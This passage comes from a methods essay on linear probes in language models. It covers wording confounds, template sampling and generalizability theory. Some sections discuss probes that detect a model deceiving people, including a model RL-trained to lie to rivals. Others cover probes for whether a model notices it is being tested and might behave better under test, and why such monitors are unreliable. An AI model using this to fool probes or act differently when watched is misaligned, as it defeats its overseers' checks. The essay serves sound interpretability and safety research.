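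A cue that all eight phrasings share would survive this test. Kwon noticed that messages from people who want criticism ask for something ("Be blunt"), while messages from people who want recognition do not, so the probe might be detecting requests. Kwon therefore rewrote the second group as requests too, such as "please just celebrate this with me", and fitted new probes. The new probes scored from about 0.9 to 1.00 across four models. But a classifier using word counts now reached 0.69, because people who ask for celebration use recognisable words.

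One of Kwon's designs removes the vocabulary cue, and the other removes the difference in requests. Kwon argues that together they rule out both cues, but this does not quite follow, because Kwon fitted a separate probe for each design. The first probe could rely on requests, and the second partly on vocabulary. If a probe fitted to the first design also worked on the second without being refitted, that would rule out both cues.

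A word-count baseline is also weak. Nothing in its input connects "flaws" with "faults", so it must fail on a phrasing with new words. A language model's vectors for individual words reflect such similarities, so a probe could generalise from one critical word to another before the model has computed anything about the sender. Garg describes a stronger comparison, conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researcher fits one probe on the model's word embeddings, the vectors for each word before context is taken into account, and another on the embeddings plus a deeper layer's activations. Only the difference between the two scores is credited to the deeper layer. The rise from 0.74 to 1.00 in Kwon's study suggests that such a difference exists, but doesn't measure its size.

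Some concepts can't be tested as cleanly because the wording is part of how people express them. When Kwon compared senders who want to vent with senders who want a solution, word counts reached 0.79, and Kwon points out that nobody can ask to vent without words that say so. A contrast between wanting support and wanting help worked better because Kwon implied the intention only through the situation. Word counts scored 0.57 there and the probe scored 0.71 to 0.86, a smaller margin but harder to explain by vocabulary.

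### A wording without the cue

Holding out a template when testing a probe works only if that template lacks the cue. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this unusually directly. In its game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In one set of experiments, the probe classifies prompts by whether they contain an honest or a deceptive instruction, the same task that several earlier studies used to train deception probes.

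The study used five wordings of this pair of instructions. In four, the honest and deceptive versions differ by contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "correct" and "wrong". The fifth has no such contrast or negation and only spells out which value to report. With one wording held out at a time, a probe at layer 8 of Google's Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC between 0.969 and 1.000 on the four wordings with contrasting words, and 0.404 on the fifth. The average of 0.87 looks like good generalisation, but it obscures the result on the only wording that tested whether the probe relied on those words.

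These results suggested that shallow layers follow the contrasting words. To check, the study fitted a probe on each wording alone and tested it on each of the others, with the prediction fixed in advance. At layer 8, transfer among the four cue-bearing wordings averaged 0.948 and never fell below 0.801. Transfer from those four to the cue-free wording averaged 0.497, which is chance. Transfer from the cue-free wording to the other four was erratic, with one result of 0.053, meaning that the probe ranked nearly every pair of examples in the wrong order.

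The problem largely disappeared deeper in the same model. By layer 20, all twenty combinations of fitting and test wording scored at least 0.962, although the scores declined again in the last third of the layers. The probe at layer 20 could no longer have depended on the contrasting words, because it also worked on the wording that lacks them.

The other two models make this harder to generalise. In Qwen2.5-14B, transfer to the cue-free wording rose from 0.507 at layer 4 to 0.999 at layer 24, then dropped to 0.806 by the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cue-free wording was the hardest target at every depth, with averages between 0.53 and 0.75. So choosing a deeper layer does not reliably avoid the effect of a cue. The matrix also uses only one fit per combination, and because there is only one cue-free wording, some other peculiarity of that wording could explain part of the pattern.

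### Cues that point the wrong way

When a cue predicts the wrong label in the test data, a probe that depends on it should score well below chance. Such a score is more informative than 0.5, which shows only that the probe detected no useful signal.

The truth datasets provide several examples. Garg fitted wording baselines on one dataset and tested them unchanged on another. Garg then compared the results with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for probes on two sizes of LLaMA-2.

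| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording baseline | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City statements, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Plain city statements | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The last row shows a cue reversing. In "x is larger than y", a statement that begins with a high number is usually true, and a classifier can learn this from the number words. In "x is smaller than y", the same rule gives the wrong answer, and the baseline got every statement wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly. It may have relied on the number words or on the model's own comparison of the numbers, but in either case it was not detecting whether the statement was true.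 The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored close to chance.

The first row is the best evidence in the table for a truth direction. The probe could have relied on a nearly perfect wording cue in the number datasets, but it still reached 0.97 on statements about translation, where the wording baseline was at chance. Its share of the headroom was therefore 0.94.

One difference between these rows is that the first probe was trained on both number datasets. A high number at the start goes with truth in one and falsehood in the other, so it doesn't predict the label when the two are combined. The datasets in the second row are opposed in the same way, because each city-country pair appears once in a plain statement and once in a negated one, with opposite labels. The rows also have different test sets, so the table isn't proof that the opposed datasets caused the difference in results.

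*The Truth Was Never Gone* comes closer to proving it, because it varies the fitting data within one task. Its prompts give the bit indirectly, through two quantities and a rule, for instance that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer than the second. When every fitting prompt used the "more than" rule, the bit was 1 exactly when the first quantity was larger. A probe fitted on those prompts in Gemma had an AUROC of 1.000 at layers 16 and 20 on new prompts with the same rule, and 0.000 on prompts with the rule reversed.

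Fitting the probe on both rules removed this shortcut. The probe was then at chance at layers 8 and 16 and did well only at deeper layers. At layer 28 it scored 1.000 on the templates it was fitted on and 0.984 on two unseen templates with new subjects, names and phrasing. The other probe's early success had come entirely from the shortcut. Even that probe recovered to 0.939 on the reversed rule at layer 28, which fits the Gemma results on wording.

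The main experiment in the same study applies this reasoning to a property that is not a cue in the wording at all. With an ally, the truth and the answer that the model should give are always the same. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies therefore receives identical labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or an answer probe. The study calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival the two are opposites, so the same scores give two AUROCs that add up to exactly one:

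AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a Gemma model that reinforcement learning had trained to lie to rivals every time, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The model's activations still contained the truth, because a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. In an untrained Llama model with one particular instruction, two probes were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals, so held-out accuracy did not reveal that they measured different things.

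The second probe in the Gemma comparison had about twice as many examples, as the study acknowledges, so separating the labels may not account for all of the gain. The prompt in this version also states the bit, so the probe might be reading a retained copy of it. Neither qualification affects the first probe's failure, which is the important result for the cue argument.

### Why free text can be worse

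In all of these cases, the researcher could break the link between label and cue by writing more templates, but has to accept whatever cues come with text that someone else wrote.

Among the truth datasets, Garg's wording baseline was more accurate on the less controlled text. Its accuracy was 0.46 on the templated city statements, which is within the margin of error of chance, and 0.62 on CommonClaim, the set of statements from GPT-3, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.65.

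Chen and colleagues fitted probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The conversations were free text, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written them while playing users with those attributes. The probes used to read the attributes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's classifier, which used only the words, reached 0.92 to 0.98, and each probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's confidence interval. The classifier was equally accurate when given only the user's side of the conversation.

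Part of this comes from the writing style of the model that produced the text. When Garg fitted the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the attribute. The rest probably comes from the instructions, since both models were told to play someone with the attribute and would naturally mention it. As Garg says, the result doesn't rule out that Llama-2-Chat has a representation of its user. But we can't tell from these conversations whether it does, and a templated set in which the same words appeared with different users would have been more informative.

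### Crossing format with context

The same problem occurs with naturalistic text in research on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This ability matters because a model that has it might behave better while being tested. The usual method is to fit a probe on benchmark questions and real chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, and chat messages do not, so format and context are almost perfectly correlated.

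Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a text's format from its purpose, evaluation or real use, by building a set of texts for each combination. The evaluations in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three widely used tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The real requests in conversational format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, sampled to match the benchmark questions in length. For real requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For evaluations in conversational format, Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

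Devbunova trained one probe to distinguish benchmark questions from chats, as is usual, and another on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of each set that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Text | Context | Usual probe | Probe fitted on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
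| First lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark items | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified almost entirely by format. At the other layers that Devbunova lists, it labelled as "evaluation" between 94.3% and 94.6% of the chats rewritten in a different format. Formality was not responsible, because the probe labelled about 0% of the chats "evaluation" when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but left them as free text. Some of the first format rewrites included an answer filled in by the rewriting model, which hid part of the effect. Removing those answers raised the share labelled "evaluation" from between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

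These are less clearly errors than the table suggests. A chat message that now has a question and four lettered options would probably look like a test item to a person who didn't know its origin. It is labelled "ordinary use" because of where the text came from. Likewise, the first line of a MuTual dialogue contains no reasoning task, and Devbunova describes this set as an approximation. A model that recognised tests perfectly well might give the same answers as the usual probe. The experiment still shows that the usual probe can't distinguish awareness of a test from sensitivity to its layout, which is Devbunova's main claim.

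If little in the text reveals the context, the second probe's score of 100% on the MuTual lines needs another explanation. Devbunova tested this probe on a random 20% of the same four sets, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. MuTual's dialogues have a distinctive style, and DeepSeek-V3's multiple-choice questions may differ from those in MMLU. A probe that picked up both differences would produce the low figure of 7.2% without any information about evaluation. Crossing the two factors removed format as a cue, but the probe could still have used the source.

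The remedy is to hold out a source, as one would hold out a template. A researcher could fit the probe on two of the benchmarks and test it on the third, and replace MuTual in the test data with a different set of conversational evaluations. A wording baseline on Devbunova's own split would take even less work, and would show how far vocabulary and layout separate the four sets. Until someone runs such tests, the fall from 94.5% to 7.2%, measured in one model, is evidence that fitting on crossed data removes the dependence on format, but much weaker evidence that the new probe reads the context.

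## When the result depends on the choice of template

The sampling argument is that a probe can pass every check for surface cues and still get a score that another researcher would not reproduce with different templates for the same concept. Statisticians' standard approach to this problem is to treat the templates in a study as a small sample of all the templates that someone could have written.

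### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists had the same problem with word lists. In an invented but typical experiment, participants see 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the researcher measures how quickly they recognise each word. To test whether people recognise nouns faster, the researcher averages each participant's times for the nouns and for the verbs, then checks whether the difference is larger than chance variation among participants would produce. This test accounts for the study having used only a sample of people, but not for its having used only a sample of words.

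In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In statistics, a factor is fixed when the study includes every case the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A researcher who ignores the variation among words treats those 40 words as if they were the whole language. The result may hold for new readers of the same words, but it doesn't support a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

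Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often the usual tests report a difference that does not exist. In extreme cases, the test that averages over words and the test that averages over participants each produced false positives at at least ten times the intended rate. Tests that allow for variation among both words and participants avoid this, but Forster and Dickinson found them very conservative when the words differ little, so they can miss real differences.

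Clark's critique changed how psychologists analysed their data, although Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that many had misunderstood it. If researchers carefully match the words in the two conditions, or use every word in both, the simpler test over participants can be enough. Probing researchers can make a similar defence when every model receives the same templates, because an easy template then raises all the scores and leaves the comparison between models unchanged. This defence doesn't hold if a template suits one model better than another.

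### A small table of scores

Suppose a researcher fits probes for one concept in three models of different sizes, using three templates. The table gives invented AUROCs.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Large | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

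A researcher who had used only template 1 would report that the concept becomes harder to read as models grow, while one who had used only template 2 would report the opposite. Both could have used thousands of sentences, and both could get the same numbers again with new sentences in the same template.

Each score is a sum of four parts. For the small model on template 1:

0.93 = 0.80 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.06

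The overall average is 0.80. The small model's average is 0.02 higher and the average for template 1 is 0.05 higher, so together they predict a score of 0.87 for the small model on template 1. Its actual score is 0.93, and the extra 0.06 is the interaction between this model and this template. For the large model on the same template, the interaction is −0.06. The small model scores 0.16 higher than the large model on template 1, of which 0.12 comes from the interaction and 0.04 from the difference between their averages.

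### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends this calculation to any measurement that depends on the researcher's choices. Cronbach and colleagues first treated it comprehensively in their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. An earlier paper, *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965), describes its subject as how adequately one can infer a "universe" score from a set of observations. In a probing study, a model's universe score would be its average score over all the templates and items that the researcher would accept as tests of the concept.

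In generalizability theory, a facet is a type of condition, such as the template. Brennan (1992) stresses in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module, that the investigator decides which conditions count, and that other investigators may find this choice irrelevant to their own concerns. A probing study should therefore state which templates its conclusions are meant to cover.

Suppose a study tests every model on every combination of template and item. An item here is a small block of facts, because an AUROC requires examples of both labels, and each block is the same in every template. The variance of a single score is then the sum of seven components.

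| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model, σ²_m | How much the models' universe scores differ |
| Template, σ²_t | How much the templates differ in difficulty, averaged over models |
| Item, σ²_i | How much the items differ in difficulty, averaged over models |
| Model by template, σ²_mt | How much the differences between models change with the template |
| Model by item, σ²_mi | How much the differences between models change with the item |
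| Template by item, σ²_ti | How much some items are harder in some templates, for all models alike |
| Residual, σ²_res | The three-way interaction and all other error, which the design can't separate |

To compare models, the researcher averages each model's scores over k templates and n items. The reliability of that comparison is

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mt/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. It lies between 0 and 1, and 0.80 is a conventional target. The formula leaves out the components for template, item and template by item because they raise or lower every model's score equally. These components matter when the claim is about the size of a score, for example that a model's activations separate true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.90.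 A second coefficient, the index of dependability, adds them to the denominator, so it is generally lower.

The formula divides the model-by-template variance only by k, the number of templates, so adding items does not reduce it. An invented example has variances of 4 for the model, 12 for model by template, 2 for model by item and 30 for the residual, in units of 0.0001.

| Templates (k) | Items (n) | Scores per model | Reliability |
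|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.62 |

With one template, reliability cannot exceed 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, however many items the researcher adds. Spreading the same 100 scores over ten templates raises reliability to 0.70. The last row has the opposite problem because it uses only one item, which leaves the model-by-item variance at its full size.

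Brennan's example of students' essays shows how Clark's fallacy inflates this coefficient. With three essay prompts and two raters, the reliability is 0.74. If the investigator treats the prompts as fixed, it rises to 0.88, because the variance from students doing better on some prompts than on others counts as real differences between students. The data are the same, but the investigator can no longer infer what would happen with different prompts. A probing study that reports a precise score from one template gains precision in the same way, by giving up inference to other templates, usually without mentioning it.

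The method can include more facets, and the researcher chooses which factor is the object of measurement. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) measures people, so its facets are the language model, the template, the format and the view. Crossing these four facets with people gives 31 variance components to estimate. Some estimates can be negative, although a true variance cannot, and the study reports these as zero.

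### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied generalizability theory to probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually get the direction for such a probe by the difference-of-averages method, using prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce ordinary use. They then apply it to a separate set of texts and compare models of different sizes. According to Noël, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score rises with model size, while Manek found that it falls. Noël asked how much such results depend on the wording of the announcements.

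Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that announce ordinary use. Each is a short template paragraph with one slot for the task. One test framing describes a monitored trial with supervisors watching the session. One ordinary framing describes a half-finished job for a user, with no grader involved. Combining each test framing with each ordinary one gives 36 pairs, and each pair gives a direction for each model. The task text is identical in every framing, so any difference between a model's directions must come from the framings.

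Noël scored the directions on 400 existing texts, made up of synthetic multiple-choice questions labelled "testing" and real user requests labelled "deployment". The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so it runs from 0 to 0.5, and a direction that ranks the texts backwards can score as high as one that ranks them correctly.

The main estimates come from four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Every row in the table below uses the monitored trial as the test framing, and only the ordinary framing changes.

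| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service handling an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Correlations over four points can easily be extreme, so Noël split the 400 texts into halves and computed each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for using half the texts. A pair of framings therefore produces much the same slope in these four models whichever texts the researcher scores. But there is only one model of each size, so this does not establish that the slope reflects model size. In the last row of the table, the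 three larger models are within 0.002 of each other, so the trend comes entirely from the smallest.

Noël also compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but on different halves of the task texts, had an average cosine of 0.9995. For directions built from different pairs, the average was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

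The first figure is high partly because of the design. Each task text appears in both framings, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of the task and leaves the effect of the framings. A single task text gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99. In Manek's materials, where the wording varies from item to item, a single item gave only 0.14. The second figure is more informative. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in direction to a part common to all the pairs, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary framing. The average of 0.37 seems to include pairs that share one framing, because those percentages imply a cosine nearer 0.27 for pairs that share neither. A cosine of 0.27 still indicates a substantial common part, because random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles.

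### More items or more framings

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. With one pair of framings and one sample of items, the reliability of a comparison between the four models was 0.018. The model-by-framing component was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item component, so an unlimited number of items would raise the reliability only to 0.021. An unlimited number of framing pairs would raise it to 0.541 with the study's own number of items, and further with more items.

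Kendall's W, a simpler calculation, leads to the same conclusion. It measures how closely several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the 36 rankings of the four models, W was 0.066. In simulated studies with the same number of rankings and models, where the models did differ, the median W was 0.740.

The result also depended on how the method was implemented, not just on the framing. Published descriptions of the method don't specify which layers to include, which tokens to drop before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts or how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with a published description, and treated the version as another facet. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. An author who tests many templates with a single piece of code has therefore sampled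 only one version of the procedure.

### A direction with no content

A direction without any information about evaluation can score 0.19 on Noël's scale, so a score of that size may not be evidence that a direction detects something. Manek had released 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped, and the direction is the average difference between the versions. Noël flipped the sign of each question's difference at random and averaged again. This keeps the questions, the model and the layers the same, but removes the information about which version is which.

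The content-free directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout. Manek's released code contains both layouts but no record of which one produced the published scores. One of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above its content-free average with one layout, and two different models did with the other.

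A content-free direction does so well for two reasons. First, the two classes of text differ in format, the same confound that Devbunova found, and a classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. These differences affect many directions in the activations, so even a random direction picks up some of them, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. Second, the scoring takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the sign, which raises the score.

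The content-free comparison concerns the cue argument and the 36 pairs concern the sampling argument, and a study could fail one test and pass the other. A score close to the content-free level means that this scoring set doesn't distinguish the original direction from the content-free one. The original direction may still have content, because two directions can get similar scores for different reasons.

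### Limits of the evidence

The main estimates of reliability rest on four models, too few for a precise figure. Noël gives no confidence interval for the 0.018, but the interval might be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, reports a reliability coefficient of 0.251 from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

Noël repeated the experiment on two more series of models. The reliability for one pair of framings was 0.067 over six sizes of Qwen3 and 0.263 over four sizes of OLMo-2, so the very low figure for Qwen2.5 did not recur in either series. In both, the model-by-framing component was again larger than the model component, and the correlation with size was again positive for some pairs and negative for others. But it was positive for 83% of the pairs in OLMo-2, compared with 58% in Qwen2.5, so a researcher who picked one OLMo-2 pair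 at random would usually have reported a positive correlation.

Another limitation is that Noël composed the framings for the study rather than randomly sampling what researchers write, and a more varied set would produce a larger model-by-framing component. Noël replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the range of the 36 pairs, so the set doesn't go beyond existing practice. This is weak support, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost every possible correlation. A better test would be to collect framings from published studies and run them all on the same models.

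Noël studied the effect of framing for only one concept, and used a second, refusal of harmful requests, only for the content-free comparison. Other measurements may be less sensitive to framing. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses the same theory to analyse three prompting strategies and argues that they account for little of the variance, even when their interaction with the model is included. This doesn't contradict Noël, because the study is not about probes and measures differences between items rather than between models, but it does show that a large prompt effect has to be demonstrated in each case.

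Reliability can be low even if every model represents the concept well. If all four models distinguished tests from ordinary use equally clearly, σ²_m would be zero and so would the reliability. Noël's result undermines claims that one model is more aware of evaluation than another, or that awareness grows with size. Noël says the result does not address whether models represent being evaluated.

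### How many templates a study needs

For a comparison between models with plenty of items, the last two terms of the formula are negligible, and the number of templates needed for a reliability of r is

k = r/(1 − r) × σ²_mt/σ²_m

For a reliability of 0.80, the first factor is 4, so the number of templates needed is four times the ratio of the two variances. In the invented example the ratio was 3, so the study needs 12 templates.

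Noël's estimate for Qwen2.5 is about nine pairs of framings, but it rests on an assumption Noël calls charitable, that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores span 0.102, while the averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. The published spread comes from a single construction, so it includes some of the interaction that extra framings are meant to average out. With the variance Noël measured, the limit of 0.021 implies a ratio of about 47, and the formula gives nearly 190 pairs even with unlimited items. For OLMo-2, where the models differed more, Noël's calculation from the measured variance gives ten pairs.

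These figures don't support a universal minimum, because the number of templates needed depends on how much the models differ. A study of nearly identical models may need more templates than is practical to write. A pilot study can estimate the ratio. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) solves the same kind of formula for the number of instruments, and adds a check that probing studies could copy. It generates artificial data in which the choice of instrument has no effect, using the same number of models as the real study, and reports how large an effect the estimators still find.

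Counting overlapping templates as independent can make a result look more reliable than it is. Noël's 36 framing pairs contain only 12 different framings. The correct analysis put the reliability of the full design at 0.257, and treating the pairs as 36 independent draws more than doubled that estimate. Small edits to one sentence frame would likewise add little to a study's sample of templates. Noël recommends reporting the score for every framing pair so that readers can see the spread.

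Many probing studies examine only one model, so they have no variance between models to estimate. They can still treat the scores on different templates as a sample and compute the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of templates. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the probe at layer 8 of Gemma averaged 0.87 on five held-out wordings, with a standard error of about 0.12. A conventional 95% interval would run from roughly 0.55 to above the maximum possible score of 1, so five wordings are too few to estimate the average over all wordings precisely.

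## Testing a templated probe on a small set of real text

Writing more templates makes a result less dependent on any one wording, but the new templates usually come from the same researcher as the old ones. The usual answer to the objection is therefore to take a probe fitted on templates and apply it, unchanged, to a small set of text from somewhere else. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the headline concepts, which are the ones that the paper's main claims rest on, and give a reason for omitting each of the others.
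2. Decide where the text will come from and write down the rule for labelling it.
3. Have people label the texts without seeing the probe's scores.
4. Freeze the probe's weights, layer, token position and threshold.
5. Run the frozen probe on the texts, along with a wording baseline fitted on the same templates.
6. If there are enough texts, refit a probe on them for comparison.
7. Report the result for every concept tested, including the failures.

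A researcher should finish the first four steps before running the probe on any of the new text, because each involves choices that could favour a good result.

### Choosing the concepts

Finding and labelling natural text takes far longer than filling in templates, so a study of ten concepts can rarely test all of them on natural text. The concepts in the paper's main claims take priority. If an abstract claims that a model represents truth, for example, a successful test of grammatical number on newspaper sentences does not support that claim.

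A researcher may have good reason to omit a concept. The concept may be so rare in ordinary writing that finding ten examples would take reading thousands of texts, or labellers may be unable to judge it from the text alone. The researcher may have included it only as a control. A poor score on the templates is also a fair reason, as long as the paper makes no claim about that concept. But the researcher needs to write the reason down in advance, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a missing concept was too rare or its probe failed.

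The main contrast in Kwon's study is whether a sender wants recognition or criticism. Kwon also fitted probes for other contrasts, such as whether the sender wants support or help, but tested only the main one on messages written without a template. This was a sensible use of limited effort, though the evidence for the other contrasts comes entirely from templates.

### The text and its labels

Both classes should come from the same source, so that the probe can't separate them by style or layout, as Devbunova's usual probe did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that separating two sources may establish little. In six models, a probe direction reliably separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. But within a fixed pool of prompts, the correlation between its scores and a judge's ratings of how much the model's answers verbalised awareness of being evaluated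 was at most 0.17. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the direction tracks only the source, but the separation doesn't rule that out either.

A researcher could repeat Kwon's test on found text, for example posts from a public forum where people share things they have made. To avoid picking only clear cases, the researcher could take the first 100 posts after a chosen date that are between 10 and 100 words long. The labelling rule would have to cover posts whose writers want both praise and advice, since Kwon's templates contain no such messages.

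A small difference in labelling rules can look like a failure to transfer. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) tested a small language model that marks grammatical concepts in language learners' sentences. On 200 new sentences that GPT-5.5 wrote and labelled, the model's score for marking exactly the right words fell from 87.6 to 62.9 out of 100, while its score for naming the right concept rose slightly to 93.5. GPT-5.5 had followed different rules about where a marked passage begins and ends, which probably explains the fall. The model is not a probe, but a frozen probe would lose points in the same way if requests for advice were labelled as criticism in the real text but not in the templated text.

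A researcher can also publish a hash of the labelling rule before labelling begins, so that readers can check that nobody changed the rule afterwards. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which describes a system for classifying legal communications, identifies each version of its labelling rules with a hash.

Labellers should not see the probe's scores, because knowing its answer may lead them to settle doubtful cases in its favour. *Meaning Contracts* (2026), a study of how models represent phrase meanings, used annotators from outside the project who saw no model output, figures or hypothesis. They chose the intended answer in 179 of 180 comparisons. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had two raters check the motives in a set of short written stories. Both agreed with the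 intended label for 96% of the texts, and at least one did for every text. The researchers left the texts unchanged after this check and released each rater's judgements.

High agreement is easier to reach in studies like these, where the researchers wrote each text to have one clear answer. Labellers will disagree more often about found text, which has no intended label to settle the matter. Dropping every disputed text restricts the test to clear cases. Suppose labellers disagree on 30 of 100 posts, and the probe gets 66 of the other 70 right, an accuracy of 0.94. If the researchers label the disputed 30 by majority vote and the probe does no better than guessing on them, its accuracy over all 100 is only about 0.81. A paper should therefore state how many texts the researchers dropped and how the probe scored on them.

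### Freezing the probe

Keeping the weights fixed is easy, but choosing the token position is harder. A probe that reads the full stop at the end of a city sentence has no obvious place to read in a forum post that ends with a question or an emoji. Counting back a fixed number of tokens from the end is also unsafe, because chat models surround each message with special markers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that these markers differ in length between models, so the same count can land on different things. Defining the position by its function is safer. Kwon's probe reads the last token before the model begins its reply, which exists for every message whatever the wording.

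If a researcher fits one probe per layer and reports whichever does best on the real text, that text has become part of the fitting data, and the reported score can be high by chance. With 12 texts in each class, the AUROC of a probe that detects nothing has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of ten such independent probes would score about 0.69 on average, and the best of 32, one for each layer of a 32-layer model, about 0.75. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so 32 layers amount to fewer than 32 independent attempts, but the bias remains. With 100 texts in each class, the average for the best of ten falls to 0.56.

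Researchers can avoid this by making the choice on other data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. For each dataset, it selected the probe with the highest AUROC on one test set, then validated the six selected probes on further sets. Selection inflates the scores on the first test set but not those on the others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) likewise used cross-validation within the original task to choose how strongly to limit the size of the probe's weights, before transferring the probe.

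The same bias affects any choice of an extreme result. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines the point in training where a model's accuracy on a task is lowest. Using the same prompts to find this dip and measure its depth could exaggerate the depth, so the researchers found the dip with one set of names and measured it with another. The same point was lowest with the second set, which suggests that the choice was not due to chance. Kwon took a similar precaution when adding the intent direction to the activations to change a model's replies. For two models, Kwon chose the layer using half of the objects and measured the effect on the other half. For the other four, Kwon used the same items for both steps and marks those results as lacking this validation.

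A change of writing style can shift every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make a frozen threshold fail. This happens when the new style adds the same vector d to every activation, because every score then changes by w · d.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows how large the effect can be. Its probes were built from XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound unsafe, and tested on OR-Bench, a separate collection. On OR-Bench the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84 for the four models, lower than on XSTest. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because these had lower scores. The default threshold of zero would have blocked about a third of the harmless requests. A reader could not have told from the AUROC alone that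 the filter would miss most toxic prompts at the threshold chosen on XSTest.

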